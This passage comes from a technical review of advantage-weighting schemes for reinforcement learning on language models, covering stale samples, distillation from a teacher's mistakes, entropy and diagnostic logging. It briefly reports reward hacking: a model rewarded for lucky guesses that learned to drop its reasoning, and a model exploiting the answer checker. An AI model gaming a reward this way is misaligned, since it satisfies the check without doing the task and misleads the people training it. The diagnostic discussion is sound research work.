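Without the old probabilities or either remedy, all three models collapsed. Either remedy prevented this and came close to GRPO. ASymPO's lead on Llama comes from one benchmark, AIME 2024, where it got 13 more answers right out of 240. On the other five benchmarks, the two methods are level. So the experiments show that a trainer can omit the old probabilities with little loss of accuracy, but they don't show that the adaptive divisor is better than a fixed factor of 0.2.

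The theorem also applies only to the loss, and balancing the loss doesn't balance the gradient updates. When the probability of a wrong one-token answer falls from 0.2 to 0.002, $S$ rises from 1.6 to 6.2. ASymPO therefore divides the push by about four times as much as before, whereas an importance ratio would divide it by 100. When the probability of a right answer rises from 0.2 to 0.998, $S$ shrinks almost to zero, and the push on the answer's score doubles from 0.5 to 1 instead of fading. ASymPO thus slows the runaway penalty on wrong answers but doesn't stop it, and it weakens the mechanism that normally limits rewards for right answers. Liu and colleagues concede that ASymPO isn't a general solution when the old and new policies are far apart.

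### A teacher's mistakes

Sometimes the failures come from a separate model, not an earlier version of the learner. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from reasoning that a stronger "teacher" wrote, and trainers usually throw away the attempts with wrong answers. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses them. The student first learns to imitate the teacher's correct reasoning, then trains on correct and incorrect reasoning together with a loss like REINFORCE's. An earlier version of the paper (2025) describes this loss as weighting the two kinds of reasoning differently and using no reference model.

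A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the new loss on 131,000 reasoning traces from an open dataset scored 83.1% on MATH-500. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model of the same size, performed about as well after training on 800,000. The new loss also did better than DPO and SimPO, a similar method that learns from pairs.

The comparison with DeepSeek's model doesn't isolate the value of the wrong reasoning, since the two training sets differ in more than size. A better test is whether the second stage improves on imitating correct reasoning alone, and the earlier version reports that it consistently did on mathematical tasks. A model can therefore still learn something from old failures, even another model's. The order of the stages probably matters, since penalties should do less damage once imitation has made the student more likely to write like the teacher.

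An importance ratio would help little here. A student assigns almost no probability to a response of thousands of words in a teacher's style, so the ratio would be close to zero for nearly every failure, and TOPR would give those failures almost no weight. Le Roux and colleagues tested only data from an earlier version of the model being trained, and expected numerical difficulties with any other source.

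### Dropping, shrinking or correcting old failures

Dropping wrong answers is the safest choice for stability, and it doesn't require the older model's probabilities. But it wastes the computing time spent generating those answers, especially on hard problems where nearly every attempt fails. It also lowered accuracy in tests by Le Roux and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues report weak results. It makes the most sense as a first stage, or when the failures are so old that the current model no longer produces similar ones.

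Shrinking the penalties on an older model's failures takes one line of code. But a fixed factor such as 0.2 applies equally to mistakes the current model still makes often and mistakes it stopped making long ago, so it weakens useful penalties along with useless ones. Lowering the baseline has the same drawback, and it also slightly rewards wrong answers when a whole group fails. For a teacher's mistakes, the best choice is probably to train by imitation first and then apply the penalties at a reduced weight.

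Correcting the old failures with a ratio is the only one of the three methods that distinguishes between those two mistakes. It requires stored probabilities, and the correction can be too severe for long answers. If each token of a 500-token wrong answer has become 1% less likely, TOPR's weight on the answer is already below 0.01, although the model may still make the same mistake in slightly different words. A trainer who uses TOPR for long reasoning should therefore log the total weight on the wrong answers and sample new answers when it is close to zero, because the model is then learning almost entirely from its successes.

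## Weighting the two signals and checking the result

Weakening penalties or shifting a baseline usually has several effects at once. Wrong answers count for less, but the updates may also shrink, and hard problems may gain influence relative to easy ones. Decugis and colleagues developed an analysis that helps separate these effects.

### Two totals for every scheme

As before, $p$ is the chance that the model solves a prompt, and $w_S$ and $w_F$ are the weights on right and wrong answers. Multiplying each weight by how often that kind of answer occurs gives two totals:

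$$m_S = p\,w_S, \qquad m_F = (1-p)\,w_F$$

The update is $m_S$ times the average gradient of the right answers, minus $m_F$ times the average gradient of the wrong ones. For a prompt that the model solves 25% of the time, the totals are:

| Scheme | $w_S$ | $w_F$ | $m_S$ | $m_F$ | $w_S+w_F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 or 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward of +1 or −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 |
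| Reward of 1 or 0, mean subtracted | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1 |
| The same, with penalties doubled | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.25 |

(The paper's own table gives plain reward a failure total of $1-p$. That fits rewards of ±1, although the table says that it assumes 0 and 1.)

The sign balance is the ratio of $m_S$ to $m_F$. Subtracting the mean makes these two totals equal at every solve rate, so doubling the penalties afterward makes the ratio 1 to 2. The ratio also helps compare published settings. On this prompt, Zhu and colleagues' weight of 0.1 on rewards gives a ratio of 1 to 30, while Tang and colleagues' weight of 0.5 on advantages gives 1 to 2.

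The last column again acts as the step size of the exact average update, so doubling the penalties makes the step on this prompt 25% larger.

We need a second prompt to see the emphasis on hard prompts. Suppose the model solves it 75% of the time. With the mean subtracted, both totals are again 0.19. These totals, $p(1-p)$, depend on the solve rate, but so do the average gradients they multiply, and the two effects cancel. The exact update is therefore $\nabla p$ on every prompt, just as it is under plain rewards of 1 and 0. Decugis and colleagues note that the totals are largest at a solve rate of 50% and conclude that the scheme favours problems of medium difficulty, but the totals alone don't determine the update.

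Multiplying all the advantages by $(1-p)^{\alpha-1}$ changes the emphasis between prompts but keeps the sign balance equal. With α = 2, the prompt solved 25% of the time has a combined weight of 0.75 and the one solved 75% of the time has 0.25. Doubling the penalties changes both the sign balance and the emphasis, giving the harder prompt a combined weight of 1.25 and the easier one 1.75.

### What happened in training

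Decugis and colleagues trained two models on 25,000 competitive programming problems: Qwen2.5-7B, which had first learned to reason by imitating another model's worked solutions, and the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model. At the start of training, the smaller model solved about 30% of its problems. The larger one solved about 50%, from a set with the easy problems removed.

To vary the sign balance, they subtracted the mean and divided every penalty by a number δ. They call this AsymGRPO. A caption in the paper blames values of δ below 1 both for a collapse in entropy and for a collapse in the weight changes. The appendix settles the matter, because a δ of 0.5 there doubles the penalties. The entropy collapse therefore belongs to δ above 1, as the main text has it. (The same appendix adds that δ above 1 preserves diversity, which contradicts the experiments.)

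Entropy fell when successes had the larger total weight. When failures had the larger total, performance rose quickly at first and then declined. Ordinary mean subtraction eventually caught up.

To find out why, the researchers looked at how training had changed the output layer, which turns a hidden embedding into token scores. Any such change is a sum of simpler changes, each of which moves the token scores along one fixed pattern. After 500 steps, a single pattern dominated under every scheme they measured. With the mean subtracted, that pattern's share of the change in the 7B model's output layer later fell to about 62%. In the runs that favoured failures, its share stayed between 78% and 96%, and most of the change in the whole network was in the output layer.

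The pattern lowered the scores of more than 99.9% of the vocabulary, including Chinese, Russian and Arabic text and words that don't occur in code. The model seems to have quickly learned what never belongs in a program, and then learned little else. Moving the last four layers back towards their starting weights erased most of the gains from doubled penalties but improved the model trained with mean subtraction.

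The proposed cause is that wrong answers differ from one another more than right answers do, so their gradients cancel except for the part they share. Hidden embeddings from right answers were 2.4 to 4.4 times as correlated as those from wrong ones. But right answers come disproportionately from easy prompts, so some of this similarity may only mean that they answer fewer different questions. A second check is evidence against this explanation. If all tokens were equally independent, what remained after averaging the wrong answers should have been 0.40 times as large as for the right ones, because there were six times as many tokens to average. It was 0.73 to 0.79 times as large, so the wrong answers cancelled less than equal independence would predict.

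The effect looked weaker in the 32B model, where the dominant pattern made up 46% of the change under stronger penalties and 2% with the mean subtracted. But that run used a δ of 0.8, while the 7B runs used 0.5 and 0.3, so its milder penalty may explain part of the difference that the paper attributes to scale.

### FADE

Since no fixed weighting seemed best throughout training, Decugis and colleagues designed one that adapts, called FADE (Focal Advantage with Dynamic Entropy). It multiplies a right answer's advantage by $(1-\bar r)^{\alpha-1}$, where $\bar r$ is the mean reward. For a wrong answer it does the same and divides by δ. Two running averages, the solve rate $\hat p$ and the entropy $\hat H$, set the controls:

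$$\alpha = \frac{3(1-\hat p)}{2\hat p}\ \text{ (kept between 1 and 3)}, \qquad \delta = 1 + \hat H - H^*\ \text{ (kept between 0.3 and 1)}$$

While the model solves less than a third of its problems, α is 3 and hard problems dominate. By the time it solves 60%, α is 1 and the extra emphasis has gone. The target entropy $H^*$ works like a thermostat setting. If it is 1.0 and entropy drops to 0.5, then δ is 0.5 and penalties double. Above the target, rewards and penalties stay balanced. Half the initial entropy worked best as a target. (Anyone who copies the printed algorithm should check the running averages, which give 98% of the weight to the newest batch and so hardly smooth anything. The two coefficients are probably swapped.)

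These are the results on 454 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, in per cent:

| Scheme | 7B, Pass@1 | 7B, Pass@100 | 32B, Pass@1 | 32B, Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtracted | 37.4 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 83.7 |
| Penalties doubled | 35.7 | 60.5 | – | – |
| Hard prompts favoured (α = 2) | 40.3 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 82.9 |
| Split emphasis | 40.0 | 64.9 | 62.8 | 83.3 |
| FADE | 40.7 | 68.2 | 63.1 | 85.3 |

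"Split emphasis" is a fixed scheme that gives rewards more weight on hard prompts and penalties more weight on easy ones. FADE had the best score in every column, but its lead at Pass@1 was only 0.4 points on one model and 0.3 on the other. Its lead at Pass@100 was clearer. The 7B model did worse when the researchers removed either control or replaced both with a fixed schedule.

The paper also reports that FADE reached its peak Pass@1 on the 7B model 20,000 steps before the best fixed scheme. This comparison is with the α = 2 scheme on an older, larger version of the benchmark, where FADE needed 30,000 steps and α = 2 needed 50,000. Split emphasis reached the same Pass@1 as FADE, 56.1%, after only 20,000 steps.

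With the 32B model, split emphasis beat FADE on the AIME mathematics problems, which were not part of the training. Its Pass@1 was 70.3% on the 2024 set, compared with 64.6% for FADE, and 58.7% on the 2025 set, compared with 52.7%. Favouring hard prompts had helped the small model, but it lowered the 32B model's Pass@1 on the 2024 set from 58.4% to 41.2%.

The AIME scores also cast doubt on the idea that a narrow weight change does harm. The researchers trained the 7B model with three entropy targets. One pattern made up 91% of the output layer's change with the highest target, compared with about 54% with the lowest. The run with the narrower change did better at one, ten and a hundred tries on both AIME sets, though the differences are small compared with the error bars. Still, a narrow weight change isn't a reason for an auditor to reject a model.

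### An entropy formula with an extra term

Decugis and colleagues support their account of entropy with a formula for how it changes in one update of step size η:

$$\Delta H \approx \eta\big[(m_S-m_F)\,H - \mathrm{Cov}(A,\log\pi)\big]$$

The covariance term is standard. If the answers with the highest advantages are already the most likely, an update concentrates the policy and entropy falls. The first term is new, and its sign as printed implies that a larger success total raises entropy, which contradicts the text's claim that a larger total speeds up entropy collapse.

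A simpler test is to give the three-token model from earlier, whose entropy was 0.898, an advantage of +1 whichever token it picks. The average advantage, which the proof identifies with $m_S-m_F$, is then 1, and the covariance is zero, so the formula predicts that entropy rises by 0.898η. But a constant baseline has no effect on the exact average update, so entropy shouldn't change.

The extra term comes from a step in the proof that replaces an inner product of two gradients with the average of $A\log\pi$. The paper says this step is exact for natural policy gradient. However, log-probability gradients always average to zero under the current policy, so even then only deviations from the mean contribute, and the result is the covariance. Keeping the extra term would require an update that could raise the log-probability of every answer at once, which is impossible because probabilities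 sum to 1.

In the corrected formula, the entropy change depends on the sum $w_S+w_F$, not on how the designer divides it. The sign balance can still affect entropy in practice, because real training departs from exact averages. Decugis and colleagues trained with clipping on an asynchronous system, so their measurements may well be right. But the formula doesn't explain those measurements, and it isn't a sound basis for choosing δ.

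### The other AsymGRPO

Gu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, gave the name AsymGRPO to a different method. Decugis and colleagues divide every penalty by the same δ. Gu and colleagues let the weights depend on the solve rate, with a separate exponent for each sign:

$$w_S = \Big(\frac{1-p}{p}\Big)^{\beta_{\text{pos}}}, \qquad w_F = \Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{\beta_{\text{neg}}}$$

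With both exponents at 0, every answer has a weight of 1. With both at 0.5, this is GRPO. The table shows the weights for a right and a wrong answer on the same two prompts:

| $\beta_{\text{pos}}$, $\beta_{\text{neg}}$ | Solved 25%: right, wrong | Solved 75%: right, wrong | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 0.5, 0 | 1.73, 1 | 0.58, 1 | 2.73, 1.58 |
| 0, 0.5 | 1, 0.58 | 1, 1.73 | 1.58, 2.73 |
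| 0.5, 0.5 (GRPO) | 1.73, 0.58 | 0.58, 1.73 | 2.31, 2.31 |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 2.69, 0.64 | 0.37, 1.55 | 3.33, 1.92 |

Gu and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on the MATH problems. Compared with constant weights, adjusting only the rewards (the second row) kept entropy higher, while adjusting only the penalties (the third row) made it lower. Both adjustments raised accuracy. An entropy bonus also raised entropy but improved accuracy less than adjusting the rewards did. Gu and colleagues conclude that the reward channel preserves "productive" entropy and the penalty channel removes "noisy" entropy.

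These names depend partly on the outcome, since the entropy is called productive because accuracy went up. Two other measurements better support the distinction. Adjusting the rewards reduced the share of prompts on which all eight answers were wrong. With adjusted penalties, each update raised the log-probability of right answers more, which suggests less damage to steps that right and wrong answers share. This benefit disappeared at an exponent of 0.75.

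The sums in the table suggest prompt difficulty as another explanation. Adjusting the rewards shifts the combined weight towards hard prompts, and adjusting the penalties shifts it towards easy ones. The proof that the two channels move entropy in opposite directions uses only the covariance term, so it holds for any scheme with the same sums. A useful control would give right and wrong answers equal weights of 1.37 on the harder prompt and 0.79 on the easier one. If the results matched those from adjusting the rewards alone, the effect would come from prompt difficulty rather than the choice of channel.

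The best setting on Qwen3-4B, with exponents of 0.9 and 0.4, averaged 59.4% over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 56.5% for GRPO and 58.8% for the best rival, a version of GRPO with a looser upper clipping limit. Raising the second exponent to 0.5 changes the weights only slightly, yet the average dropped to 56.6%, so either the method is very sensitive or much of the difference is noise. Gu and colleagues also chose 0.9 and 0.4 because that pair scored best in a grid of results. With the same exponents, two other Qwen models still gained a little over 2 points each.

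### Whether a right answer is better evidence

Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *MASPO* that penalties deserve less trust than rewards. In their view, a right final answer verifies the reasoning that led to it, but a wrong one doesn't show which step failed, so a penalty also falls on the good steps. They worry most about failures on easy prompts, which GRPO penalises heavily although they are often near misses.

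Their method replaces the hard clipping limit with a gradual one. As a penalised token becomes less likely than it was at sampling, its penalty fades along a bell curve, which is narrower when the advantage is more negative. If one answer in eight is wrong, that answer has an advantage of −2.65, and at the recommended setting the curve is 7% narrower than it would be without this adjustment. If seven in eight are wrong, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38, and the curve is 1% narrower. When a token that was very likely at sampling has halved in probability, 86% of its penalty remains in the first case and 88% in the second.

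MASPO improved average accuracy over GRPO by about 3 points on models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Turning off the adjustment for both signs made entropy fall too fast early on but lowered the best accuracy only slightly. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from MASPO's other parts, the gradual limit itself and a wider range for unlikely tokens, so the experiments are weak evidence for the claim about reliability.

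The claim is also only partly right, because a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. Two mistakes may cancel, or the model may guess. Suppose it can really solve a four-option question 2% of the time and guesses at random otherwise. It is then right on 26.5% of attempts, and 92% of those right answers are guesses. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as on AIME, only about 5% of its right answers are guesses.

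Lucky guesses matter most on hard prompts, where real solutions are rare. On these prompts, GRPO, MASPO and the base formula of both AsymGRPO methods give each success the largest weight or the most room for an update. Qwen3-8B-Base was rewarded for such guesses and learned to write answers without any working.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes right answers are verified truths. How well this assumption holds depends on the task and the checker. A designer can test it by having people mark the individual steps in a sample of answers, then counting how many good steps were penalised and how many bad steps were rewarded. These counts can help the designer decide which signal to trust less.

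### Comparing weights fairly

The main difficulty in all these studies is that changing the weighting usually changes something else as well. A comparison of two weightings should use the same starting model, problems, number of answers per prompt, number of updates per batch and clipping limits. It should also use the same entropy bonus, the same penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the same method of averaging the loss over long and short answers. The samples should be equally old, because a shift in the baseline that is harmless on fresh answers can cause a collapse on old ones.

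The choice of weighting scheme also affects step size. Decugis and colleagues found that the α = 2 scheme produced gradients only 0.27 times as large as mean subtraction did, so matching the step size required a learning rate 3.7 times as high. With an optimiser that rescales its updates, such as AdamW, that correction could make the steps too large. It is safer to try several learning rates for each scheme and compare the best runs.

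To change the sign balance alone, she can divide both weights by their sum on each prompt. Doubling the penalties gave weights of 0.75 and 0.50 on the prompt solved 25% of the time. Dividing by 1.25 makes them 0.60 and 0.40, which add up to 1, as the weights did before the doubling. On the prompt solved 75% of the time, the weights become 0.14 and 0.86. The exact average update is then the same as when the mean is subtracted, so any remaining difference comes from the path training takes. To change only the emphasis on hard prompts, she can multiply both weights on a prompt by the same factor.

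Each scheme also needs several training runs. The error bars that Decugis and colleagues report come from resampling a trained model's answers, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs. The designer should use one set of problems to choose the stopping point and another to report scores.

### What to log

No single measure is enough. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each half the time. Both have a Pass@1 of 50%. With ten tries, the first model still solves 50% and the second solves 99.9%. The designer should log at least these measures on held-out problems:

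| Measure | Warning sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | Stays flat while training reward rises | The model exploits the checker or has memorised the training problems |
| Pass@k at a large k, such as 100 | Falls while Pass@1 rises | The model has lost some of its ways to solve problems |
| Entropy | Drops quickly | The policy is settling too early |
| Entropy | Climbs sharply | Penalties are pushing probability onto nonsense |
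| Length of right answers | Shrinks steadily | The model is guessing without working |
| Length of wrong answers | Grows steadily | The model is rambling, or the loss penalises long answers too little per token |
| Log-probability of known right answers | Falls | Penalties are damaging good steps |

Large-k scores are misleading if the answers are easy to guess. A hundred random guesses at a four-option question almost certainly include the right one, so it is better to use problems with many possible answers, or programming tasks with thorough tests.

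Entropy is best used as a warning sign rather than a target. Decugis and colleagues found no correlation between a policy's entropy and its Pass@100, and Gu and colleagues improved accuracy both when raising entropy and when lowering it. If entropy falls but large-k Pass@k holds steady, the model's wording may only have become less varied.

Tracking the log-probability of a fixed set of right answers reveals slow damage over the whole run. Gu and colleagues' measurement compares the log-probability of newly sampled right answers just before and just after an update, and so identifies the setting causing the damage. A decline on the fixed set can be benign, but it is more worrying when Pass@1 also falls.

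These signs together suggest what to change. If entropy and large-k Pass@k fall while Pass@1 rises, she can reduce the weight on successes, starting with the prompts the model already solves reliably. If entropy climbs and the log-probability of right answers falls, she should weaken the penalties or use fresher samples. If right answers get shorter and a reader finds no reasoning in them, the checker is rewarding the wrong thing, and changing the weights won't help much.
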